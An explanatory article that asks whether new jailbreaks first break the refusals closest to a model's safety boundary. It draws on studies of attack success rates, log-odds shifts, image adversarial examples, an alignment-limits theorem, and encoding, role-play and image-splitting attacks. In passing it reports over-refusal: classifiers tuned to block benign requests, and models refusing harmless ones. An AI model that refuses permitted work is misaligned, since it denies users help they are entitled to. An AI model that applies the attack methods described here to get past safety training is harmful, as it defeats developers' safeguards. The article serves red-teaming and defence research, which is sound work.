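# Do outputs near a model's safety boundary give way first to new jailbreaks?

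## What a jailbreak is and what "near the boundary" means

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt with new text, called a completion, one fragment of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or malware. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model produce what it was trained to refuse. Attackers keep finding new ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

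Researchers disagree about which refusals a new jailbreak will undo. Some expect it to elicit the outputs that the model only narrowly avoids, and infer that fixing those weak points should protect against unseen attacks. Others think new jailbreaks work by reaching inputs that safety training never covered, or by exploiting internal representations that many models share. Testing either view requires defining "narrowly", which has at least three meanings here.

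### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to continue text from the internet will probably produce unsafe completions, because nothing in that training discourages them. Developers therefore add fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of wanted and unwanted replies. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) describe the usual methods in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model safe replies and makes them more probable. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains a reward model to score replies and then trains the language model to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, without a separate reward model.

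All of these methods change probabilities rather than install a rule. The training makes the model more likely to refuse prompts like those in the training set, and the developer hopes that this carries over to other prompts.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes how an industry consortium tests models for weaknesses to jailbreaks. The evaluator starts with a seed prompt that asks for something hazardous in plain words, then rewrites it with an adversarial technique, such as role-play or encoding, to get an attack prompt. If the model answers the seed prompt, it has failed an ordinary safety test. The jailbreak test measures how much worse the model behaves on the attack prompt than on the seed prompt.

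### Attack success rate and the judge

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a completion judged harmful. The judge may be a rule, another language model or a person. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three ways to calculate the rate: the average over all attempts, the share of harmful goals on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, and the share on which at least one of several variants of the attack succeeds. If a tester asks a model ten harmful questions ten times each, and each question yields exactly one harmful completion, the first method gives 10% and the second gives 100%.

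The choice of judge can matter more than that. The crudest judges search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every completion without them as a success, so even a muddled or irrelevant answer counts as a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks written in languages with little training text. The average success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language-model judge with stricter instructions. Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

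Some automated judges also flag many completions that people do not consider harmful. In a blind audit of 500 completions for *Escaping Alignment* (2026), people agreed that a completion was harmful in only 14% of the cases that one judge had flagged on a small model, compared with 79% for another judge. Even a completion that does comply may be of little use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the loss of quality under a jailbreak ranged from near zero to over 90%, depending on the attack.

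Judges presumably disagree most about completions that are only just harmful. When an experiment reports many failures near the boundary, the cause may therefore be weak refusals or a judge that misclassifies borderline completions.

### Three boundaries

The safety boundary is the line between safe and unsafe, and the margin of a prompt or completion is its distance from that line on some stated scale. But people use the term "safety boundary" for at least three different lines.

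The policy boundary is the line a developer draws in writing between what its model should and should not produce, as in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). For cybersecurity, Anthropic has also published a list of four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk "dual use", low-risk "dual use", and benign work such as debugging. Such a list ranks the categories but doesn't measure how far apart they are. A completion is near the policy boundary if informed readers could disagree about whether the policy allows it, or if a small change in its content would change the verdict.

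The classifier boundary is the score above which a safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or completions for harm, blocks them. If the threshold is 0.50 and a completion scores 0.45, its margin is 0.05. The threshold may differ from the policy, sometimes because the developer chose to set it that way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the company released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were likely benign. This results in over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin", meaning a band of blocked requests, whereas a margin as defined above is the distance of one case from the boundary.

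The model boundary is the point at which the model itself, without a classifier, switches from refusing to complying. This boundary is blurred because the model samples its completions at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and answer the same prompt the next time. We can therefore describe a prompt by the probability p that the model complies, and put the boundary at p = 50%, though that figure is a convention. A user who makes N independent attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of getting at least one compliant completion. If p is 1%, the model will usually look safe in a single test, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. Nguyen and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they sampled 100 responses to each request without changing its wording, and the attack success rate reached 50% under their stricter judge.

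A question about household chemicals shows how far apart the three lines can be. Someone asks why bleach and ammonia-based cleaners must never be mixed, and what to do after breathing the fumes. The completion explains the danger and advises the person to leave the room, get fresh air and call a poison centre. This is far from the line in the written policy. Anthropic tells its model always to give basic safety information when life is at risk and faults refusals based on "superficial features", while ruling out real help with the synthesis of dangerous chemicals, even for someone who probably has a good reason to ask. But a classifier may score the completion at 0.45, just under its threshold, because it mentions toxic gas. The model may give the answer 99 times in 100, far from the point where it would switch to refusing. (These figures are invented.) The same completion is then borderline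 for the classifier, but not under the policy or for the model. A classifier can also give a low score to a dry, textbook-style paragraph that contains a detail the policy forbids.

Some methods measure how sharply a model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes slightly. High sensitivity does not necessarily mean that a prompt is close to the model's safety boundary, because behaviour can also change sharply far from it. *JailBound* (2026), which uses a signal of this kind, warns that the signal does not estimate distance to the boundary.

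### Defining an unsafe output and enforcing the definition

A jailbreak can succeed because the policy didn't cover the case or because the model didn't follow the policy. Kim and colleagues isolated the second cause by defining a completion as unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple". Because that definition is unambiguous, any failure had to be one of enforcement.

The researchers wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple" and tested three open models of about seven billion parameters, which was small even then. Before being trained to avoid the word, the models left it out of 11 to 15% of their answers to the test questions. After training with direct preference optimisation, all three avoided it every time. The researchers then used a search algorithm with full access to each model's internals to find text that would bring the word back when added to a question. With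 that text added, the models avoided "purple" at most 3.5% of the time.

One detail deserves more attention than it usually gets. The researchers had continued the training far past the point at which the gap between the model's preference for the safe reply and its preference for the unsafe one levelled off. On ordinary questions, in other words, these models were not narrowly avoiding the word at all. A comfortable margin on familiar prompts gave almost no protection against an unfamiliar one. (This does not refute the idea that small margins fail first, since nearly everything failed and there was hardly any order left to observe.)

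Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the defence by adding ten of the attack strings at random to half of the training questions and retraining the models. Against ten fresh strings, which the same algorithm had found on the models before the repair, the defence held in 100% of cases. A developer who stopped testing there would have reported a perfect defence. But when they ran the algorithm again on the repaired models, the rate fell to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%. For the last of the three, they also had to drop the chat template, the standard formatting around a prompt. The repair did make the search longer on one model, from 500 steps to 2,300.

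Checking the completion itself works far better on this problem, because a filter that deletes any text containing "purple" cannot fail. With real harms, the hard part is again defining what counts as harmful. When Kim and colleagues used the classifier that judges outputs in HarmBench, a well-known benchmark, to filter a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of them.

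These are small models from 2023, and an attacker who can see a model's internals has an advantage that users of a commercial chatbot lack. Despite both limitations, the distinction between the policy's boundary and the model's own still holds, because a policy can draw a clear line while the model's boundary lies elsewhere.

### What carries over, and how far

The word "transfer" has more than one meaning in this debate. A jailbreak transfers to new questions if it was built on some requests and works on others. The strings in the Purple Problem did this; the researchers optimised them on ten training questions and tested them on separate ones. A jailbreak transfers to other models if it was built against one model and also works on another. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) formally defines a prompt as transferring from one model to another if it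 induces harmful behaviour in both, by the same criterion of harm.

A defence transfers to new attack types if training against some kinds of jailbreak also protects against a kind that was absent from the training data. The proper test uses a held-out attack, a type that the developer deliberately kept out of training. The ten fresh strings in the Purple Problem were not a held-out attack, because they came from the same algorithm as the old ones. The second round of attacks was harder for a different reason. It was adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusted it in response to the defence.

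Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently gets harmful and accurate information out of a model over the many exchanges a harmful project would need, which is much stronger than getting a single toxic remark. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding narrow and non-universal. Fox Business, drawing largely on unnamed officials, reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the bypass opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had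 shown the researchers' paper, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had refused to review code for security issues but complied when asked to fix the code. Her account fits the narrow reading, though she did not regard this as a bypass at all.

### The prediction claim and the repair claim

No single paper appears to state the whole argument about borderline outputs, so it has to be pieced together from several. The argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse.

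The prediction claim is that a new jailbreak will undo the refusals with the smallest margins, meaning those closest to a stated boundary, first or at least more often than the others. The claim can be true when distance is measured on one scale and false on another, so the model's own tendency to comply can't be inferred from a good classifier score.

The repair claim is that training on failures near the boundary protects against attacks absent from the training data. A fair test should use an attack held out of training. Ideally, it would also include a comparison with the same amount of training on cases far from the boundary, because any extra safety training might help a little.

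The prediction claim could hold while the repair claim fails. Suppose a model complies with three plain requests 20%, 2% and 0.1% of the time, and a new jailbreak multiplies the odds of compliance by ten for each. The rates become about 71%, 17% and 1%. The request with the smallest margin fails most often, as predicted. Now the developer trains the model on that request until it complies with the plain version only 0.1% of the time. If the model learned a general reluctance, the jailbroken version becomes safer too. But if it learned only to refuse that wording, the jailbreak still succeeds 71% of the time, even though the margin has grown.

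In that case the repair has also made the measurement misleading, because the request now looks as safe as the third one but isn't. Even if the training generalises to the jailbreaks in circulation, the repair can still fail, because an adaptive attacker can search for a new jailbreak against the repaired model, as Kim and colleagues did.

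## The argument that borderline outputs give way first

The prediction claim is easiest to believe if a jailbreak makes the model less reluctant in general, moving every prompt the same distance towards compliance. Only prompts that start close enough to the boundary then cross it. The argument takes a few lines of algebra, which also show the assumptions it depends on.

### One shift for every prompt

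If the model gives a harmful completion to a prompt x with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the score s(x) is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A score of zero means that p is 50%, which is the model's own safety boundary. The further the score is below zero, the larger the margin. An attack adds a shift d to the score, which multiplies the odds by e^d, so a shift of 5 makes the odds about 148 times larger. The new probability is sigmoid(s(x) + d), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts log-odds back into a probability.

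The table shows two attacks on three invented prompts. The uniform attack shifts every prompt by 5, and the uneven attack shifts A by 2 and C by 10.

| Prompt | Harm probability without attack | Log-odds | After the uniform attack | After the uneven attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.60 | – |
| C | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.015 | 0.69 |

If d is the same for every prompt, the order cannot change, because adding the same number to every score leaves the highest score highest. Every attack then produces the same ranking of prompts by weakness, and attacks differ only in how far down the list they reach. A developer who learned the ranking from one attack, or from plain prompts alone, would know what the next attack was going to break. (A uniform shift is more than the argument strictly needs. Any change that kept the order would do.)

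The claim is about the failure rate under attack, not how much the attack raises that rate. A uniform shift of 10 raises A's rate by about 90 percentage points and B's by nearly 99, because A had less room to rise. A very strong attack also pushes almost all failure rates towards 100%, as happened in the Purple Problem, which leaves little difference between outputs to observe.

The ranking matters even when nobody attacks. Over 100 attempts, prompt B has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful completion, and prompt C has a 1% chance. B's failure rate of 1% per attempt is plausible. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 0.72 to 1.40% of completions sampled with the randomness turned up were harmful, on prompts that the models answered harmlessly when they always chose the likeliest next fragment. C's failure rate is very hard to measure. If a tester draws 100 completions and sees no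 failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That result can't distinguish B from C, even though their failure rates per attempt differ by a factor of about 100.

### When the shifts differ

Under the uneven attack, A reaches 0.45 and C reaches 0.69, so C is now the more dangerous prompt, even though it looked a thousand times safer before the attack.

One prompt overtakes another when the difference between their shifts exceeds the difference between their starting scores. A and C start 7.0 apart, so shifts that differ by 8 are enough to swap them. A and B start 2.4 apart, so any difference above 2.4 could do the same. The prediction claim could therefore hold roughly over a wide range of prompts and still be useless for predicting which of two borderline prompts gives way first.

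The claim becomes weaker as the shifts become more uneven relative to the spread of the starting scores. Suppose that the shifts from each attack vary around an average, independently of the starting scores and of the shifts from other attacks. The correlation between the scores under two attacks is then σs²/(σs² + σd²), where σs is the spread of the starting scores and σd is the spread of the shifts. If the shifts vary half as much as the starting scores, the correlation is 0.8. If they vary equally, it is 0.5, and if the shifts vary twice as much, it is 0.2. The dispute is therefore partly about the ratio of σd to σs, which experiments can estimate.

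The assumption of independence favors the claim, though. Developers probably train hardest against the most dangerous requests, so those prompts may have the lowest scores because of safety training. If a jailbreak simply undid that training, it would shift those scores the most, and the prompts would rank as they did before the training. Two jailbreaks of this kind would produce very similar rankings. A developer could then use the results of one jailbreak to predict those of the next, but couldn't predict either from the margin on plain prompts.

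There are signs that real shifts are uneven. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by 7.57 percentage points overall, yet three of the five large systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain prompts. That result is preliminary, and the report recommends further investigation, but it illustrates how d can be negative. Attacks that supplied a legitimate-sounding frame or a structured format for the answer also tended to succeed more often than attacks that altered the surface of the request. *AJAR* (2026) reports that access to software tools changed which harmful behaviours attackers could elicit, rather than making all of them easier to elicit.

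*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring "union coverage", the share of prompts that at least one variant of an attack breaks. If each prompt had a fixed breaking point on a common scale, the strongest variant would break every prompt that the weaker ones break, and union coverage would equal the strongest variant's success rate. Much higher union coverage suggests that the variants succeed on different prompts, though some of the excess will be luck. If two equally strong variants each shift prompt B by 5, each will break it 60% of the time, but at least one will break it 84% of the time. Testers need repeated samples to tell luck apart from a real difference in ranking.

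### The idea's origin in image classifiers

The idea that small margins fail first predates chatbots and comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a class such as "ship" or "plane". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier mislabels it. A natural measure of a picture's vulnerability is its distance to the nearest point at which the classification changes.

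Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, computed the nearest boundary point to each of several pictures for a network that classified ships and planes. One picture was 0.178 from its nearest point and another was 2.14 away, about twelve times as far.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, define a picture's "attackability" as the smallest change that makes an attack on it succeed. They found that different attack methods ranked pictures in almost the same order, so adjusting the threshold was enough to identify the same pictures as weak under a different attack. This is close to the prediction claim. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies the same definition to text classifiers, so the notion isn't limited to pictures.

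But the two attacks in Raina and Gales's main experiments are closely related. Both follow the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, though the weaker attack takes one step and the stronger takes many. Both also measure the size of a change in the same unit. A jailbreak that recasts a request as fiction and one that encodes it have no obvious common unit, so agreement among image attacks is weak evidence of agreement among jailbreaks.

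The image research also measures distance in the input, by how much the picture has to change, whereas s(x) measures the model's output. For small changes, the distance is roughly the size of the score divided by its slope, which is how fast the score changes with the input. If two pictures both have a score of −4 but their slopes are 2 and 20, their distances are about 2 and 0.2. For an attack that can change the input by at most a fixed amount, assuming a uniform shift in scores means assuming that the slope is the same everywhere.

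Raina and Gales found that a classifier's own confidence was worse at identifying vulnerable images than a small network they had trained for the purpose, and concluded that uncertainty is "an inadequate proxy" for distance to the boundary. Dividing the score by its slope to estimate that distance may not help much, because boundaries curve. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that a standard estimate of this type could be too small by a factor of 20 or more as a result. Image research therefore supports ranking by distance better than ranking by score, but the log-odds argument depends on ranking by score.

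### Why attacks transfer between classifiers

An adversarial picture made for one classifier often fools another. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) suggested that this is partly because the boundaries of different image models line up closely. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how closely in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained several types of model to recognise handwritten digits and to detect malware. From each test case, they moved in a straight line until one model changed its answer, then measured how far the other model's boundary was from that point along the same line. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the test case to either boundary.

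An attack that slightly overshoots one boundary is therefore likely to cross the other too. For one pair of neural networks, the boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. The attack moved the picture by 5.

This suggests that weak points come partly from the task and data the models share, which gives the prediction claim some support. But the experiment tried one kind of attack on several models, while the prediction claim concerns several kinds of attack on one model. Tramèr and colleagues also showed that attacks do not always transfer between models. They altered two central pixels in pictures of 3s and 7s so that together the pixels gave a clue to the right answer that a quadratic model could use but a linear model could not. Both models remained easy to fool, but an attack on one had no effect on the other. Models can share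 a task and still have different weak points if they rely on different features.

### Training hardest near the boundary

Image researchers also tried the corresponding repair. Adversarial training teaches a classifier on attacked pictures with their correct labels. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a network has too little capacity to defend the surroundings of every picture and should not waste it on pictures that are already safe. The method counts the steps κ that a standard attack needs to change the classification, up to a maximum K, and weights each picture by

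w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))],

where λ is a setting that the developer chooses. With λ = 0 and K = 10, a picture that the classifier gets wrong before the attack takes a step has a weight of almost 1. A picture that holds out for five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that survives all ten has a weight close to zero.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method raised accuracy under a 20-step attack to 53.8%, from 46.7% with ordinary adversarial training. It lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about one percentage point. This looks like good evidence for repairing the weak points first.

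A few months later, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained the network and changed one detail of the attack's calculation. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, below what ordinary adversarial training had achieved against the standard attack. The changed attack worked less well on the ordinary network, so it was not simply a stronger attack. They attribute the drop to gradient masking, in which training damages the signal that an attack follows but leaves the weakness in place. The geometry-aware paper also acknowledges that its method does not perform equally well against all existing attacks.

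Tramèr and colleagues had found something similar in 2017. Adversarially training one of two networks widened the gap between their boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, which was far too little to stop attacks developed on the other network. In *Not So Robust After All* (2023), the average distance to the boundary of one adversarially trained network was still smaller than the changes it had been trained against. The image research is therefore better evidence for prediction than for repair. The weighted training failed under an attack its developers had not used, which is the kind of failure the repair claim has to rule out.

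### A theorem about what prompts can elicit

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) comes nearest to giving the argument a formal basis for language models. It proves that, under certain assumptions, for each behaviour to which a model gives a non-zero probability, there is a prompt that will bring it out. The proof contains an additive shift very like d.

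They begin by giving every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, with −1 the worst. They then treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The weight α is the bad component's share before any prompt. The number β describes how easily the components can be told apart. For sentences drawn from the bad component, the logarithm of the ratio of their probability under the bad component to their probability under the good one averages more than β. The number γ is negative, and the bad component's average score is at most γ for every prompt.

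A prompt changes the components' weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The odds of the bad component start at α/(1 − α), and the prompt multiplies them by P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt). Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Each sentence typical of the bad component adds more than β to the log-odds on average, so n such sentences add at least about βn. With enough of them, the bad component dominates and the model behaves as that component would.

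The theorem turns this into a length. For any small ε, a prompt exists that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.6 sentences if α is one in ten thousand and 4.4 if training cuts α to one in a hundred million. The attacker therefore needs fewer than two extra sentences to overcome a ten-thousandfold reduction in the bad component.

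Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. They couldn't inspect the model's bad component directly, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used that as a stand-in. They estimated from the way the original drifted towards the copy that it would switch to bad behaviour after about three sentences, and it did switch at a similar length.

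The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem needs parts that remain distinguishable as the prompt grows, and a bad part that stays bad after every possible prompt. It also assumes that each sentence has a true score. It guarantees bad behaviour only in the next sentence, not a long and accurate answer to a dangerous question. The theorem would not apply if training removed a behaviour entirely (α = 0), and it does not cover a separate safety classifier that reads the completion. It still applies if a developer samples n completions and keeps the best-behaved one, which lengthens the required prompt by only ln(n)/β sentences, or about one sentence for n = 100 and β = 5.

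The theorem is compatible with both the prediction claim and its opposite, depending on β. If β were the same for all behaviours, those with the largest α would need the shortest prompts and would give way first. But β can differ. A behaviour with α = 0.01 and β = 1 needs about 4.6 sentences before the bad component is as likely as the good one. A behaviour with α = 0.0001 and β = 5 needs only 1.8, although it starts out a hundred times rarer. Wolf and colleagues also point this out. In addition, α differs from s(x) in that it describes a behaviour of the whole model rather than a single prompt.

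### What the repair claim needs in addition

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not establish the repair claim, since the model may learn to refuse only the wording it trained on. Suppose training lowers prompt B's plain score by 4 in log-odds. If the attack still adds 5, the failure rate under attack drops from 60% to 2.7%. If the rate stays at 60%, the attack's shift has grown from 5 to 9 and cancelled the whole improvement.

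If training lowers the plain score by r and raises the attack's shift by c, the score under attack falls by r − c. The repair claim requires c to be well below r for attacks absent from the training data. This means the plain wording and the new attacks must all act through some common quantity, such as a general willingness to help with the request, and training must lower that quantity. A test on plain prompts measures only r, and a test on familiar attacks gives little evidence about c for new ones.

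Developers still have a good practical reason to train on borderline prompts, because they can find those prompts' failures. In 1,000 completions, prompt A yields about 100 harmful ones and B about 10, while C will most likely yield none. Training also acts more strongly on A. A common penalty for harmful completions is −ln(1 − p), which changes with the score at a rate of p, so training pushes A's score down a thousand times as strongly as C's. Focusing on A is efficient if lowering its score also lowers C's. If it doesn't, C's score stays the same, and an attack that raises it by 10 will work as well as it did before training.

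Wolf and colleagues offer one reason to worry that c could be large. On the two behaviours they tested, they estimated β to be about five times smaller for a model without safety training than for the chat model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses a reward model, may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger with the right prompt. They leave this as a conjecture, and their estimates rest on fine-tuned stand-ins. If training reduced α from about 0.7% to three in ten million while β rose from 1 to 5, the model would look more than 20,000 times safer before any adversarial prompt, but the prompt needed to make it misbehave would shrink from five sentences to three.

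## Two rival explanations of why jailbreaks work and transfer

In the log-odds argument, a jailbreak pushes a request toward the safety boundary, so it matters how close the request was to begin with. Jailbreaks may instead work because they use kinds of input that safety training left out, or because they exploit internal representations that many models share. In either case, the request's initial distance from the boundary would matter much less.

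### Inputs that safety training never covered

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two failures of training, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Some jailbreaks exploit the conflict by adding an instruction that looks harmless but makes a refusal awkward, such as one dictating how the answer should begin. The model tends to comply because training also penalised it for refusing harmless instructions, and because a refusal is unlikely to follow a cheerful opening. On GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a dictated opening elicited harmful answers to seven of 32 test requests, while a neutral greeting elicited two. Banning the usual phrases of refusal worked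 on eight requests, and reversing the ban worked on none.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining, the initial training on a vast body of text, includes far more kinds of writing than safety training does. A model can learn a text encoding during pretraining and follow instructions written in it, although its safety training probably contained no encoded requests to refuse. A more capable model can have this weakness when a less capable one doesn't. When Wei and colleagues encoded the 32 requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 to 12. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, and 29 of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

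The 32 requests came from the developers' own safety tests, so the models should have been well prepared for them. When the requests were worded plainly, GPT-4 answered one and Claude answered none. The best attack on GPT-4, which combined several simple attacks, worked on 94% of the requests, and a different combination worked on 84% with Claude. Each model answered every request under at least one of 28 attacks. To check that they had not tuned the attacks to those requests, Wei and colleagues tried the best ones on 317 others that neither model would answer when asked plainly. The highest success rates were 93% on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude.

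If this explanation is right, the margin of a plainly worded request is little evidence of its safety, because the reworded version is a different input, and safety training may never have lowered the model's log-odds of complying with it. Suppose the log-odds for two requests were 1 and 2 before safety training, which lowered them to −4 and −12. The model now complies with the first about 2% of the time and with the second almost never. If safety training has no effect on a new wording, the log-odds for the reworded requests are 1 and 2 again, and the model complies with them 73% and 88% of the time, more often for the request that had the larger margin.

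Wei and colleagues didn't measure the margins, so their experiment doesn't show that this happens. For their main results, they turned off the randomness in sampling and took one completion per prompt, so a request with a 1% chance of compliance would look the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance. A success rate of 93% also leaves few refusals to compare. They acknowledge that their evidence that safety training missed these inputs is indirect, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private.

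Their results are more informative about what happens when a developer trains against a known attack. The role-play attack that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded on 24 of the 32 requests there and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role-play. Under the same attack, Claude even refused a harmless control request. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked on Claude. The training seems to have blocked one kind of attack and caused some over-refusal, without protecting against other kinds. This evidence comes from one model, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of that training used borderline cases.

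Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve either problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the conflict between objectives is part of the training. More capable models can also handle more kinds of input, which safety training then has to cover. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter can't detect harm in a message it can't decode.

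### The same request in a different form

Mismatched generalisation is a broad idea that is hard to test without knowing what a developer trained on. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) narrow it to something they can measure without that knowledge. They keep the meaning of a request fixed and change only its form, such as its language, the number of conversational turns, or whether the words appear as text or in an image. Safety generalises structurally if a safe response to one version guarantees a safe response to every version with the same meaning. This definition excludes attacks that work through competing objectives, because they can add instructions that change the meaning.

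Some of the largest differences appeared when they presented 500 harmful requests as plain text, as an image of the text, or as several images that each showed part of the text. The table gives the attack success rates for four models.

| Model | Plain text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
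| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash looked safer than GPT-4o on plain text but was far more vulnerable to a single image. No form of input was safest for every model, so a developer could not estimate the risk from images by adding a fixed amount to the results of a text-only test.

Averages can hide such differences. Across the models in another experiment, single-turn attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time and multi-turn attacks 24.1%. But of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single turn. Random sampling would produce some attacks that worked in only one form, but if the two forms were equally effective, there should be about as many of each kind.

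The judging in these experiments was lenient, since Broomfield and colleagues counted any score above zero as a success. A low success rate also doesn't always show that a model is safe. The models properly understood only 2.83% of the instructions that appeared as images in Welsh or Tamil, against 44.82% of those in the same languages as text, so many of the failed attacks probably failed because the model could not read them. An unfamiliar form doesn't always lead to compliance, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless requests in unusual visual formats.

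The best evidence for the coverage explanation comes from a defence that needs no retraining. The model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction, then answers the original input only if it does not refuse the rewritten version. Broomfield and colleagues tested this defence on GPT-4o against the two kinds of visual attack that had worked best on that model. The attack success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. The model could already refuse most of these requests when they were put in a familiar form. If their meaning had put them near the boundary, rewriting them should have helped much less. However, an attacker who knew about the rewriting step could try to mislead it too.

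*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) restates the distinction as behavioural safety (refusing particular wordings) versus structural safety (avoiding the harm however someone words the request). It recommends that developers report the gap between success rates for known and new attacks. A small gap would be evidence of structural safety, but a low success rate on known attacks alone would not.

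### Representations that models share

Gaps in coverage explain why a rewording can defeat one model. They explain less clearly why the same prompt can also defeat another company's model, which had different safety training. Developers might happen to leave similar gaps. Another possible explanation comes from image research. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2019 finding by Ilyas and colleagues that different classifiers learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help classification but that an attacker can easily disturb.

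Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for the equivalent in language models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 attack prompts, and sampled ten completions per prompt from each of 20 open models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. A language-model judge scored each completion from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

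They define a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest. A prompt that scores 1 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.1 but a success of 1.

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally, about four-fifths of the way through each network. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The similarity is the number of neighbour pairs on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. If the models share 44 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 44/156, or 0.28. This measure doesn't depend on the scale or orientation of the activations, so it works for networks of different sizes.

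They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on a source model predicts its success on a target model, counting a score of at least 0.5 as success. They measured the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt that fails, so guessing would give 50%. This probability depends only on how the prompts rank, so it could be high even if few attacks worked on the target.

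Strength predicted transfer better between more similar models. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity was closer to sufficient than necessary for transfer. In a research talk, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large, giving 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six were Llama models, and models from one family often share training data, which could produce both the similarity and the transfer.

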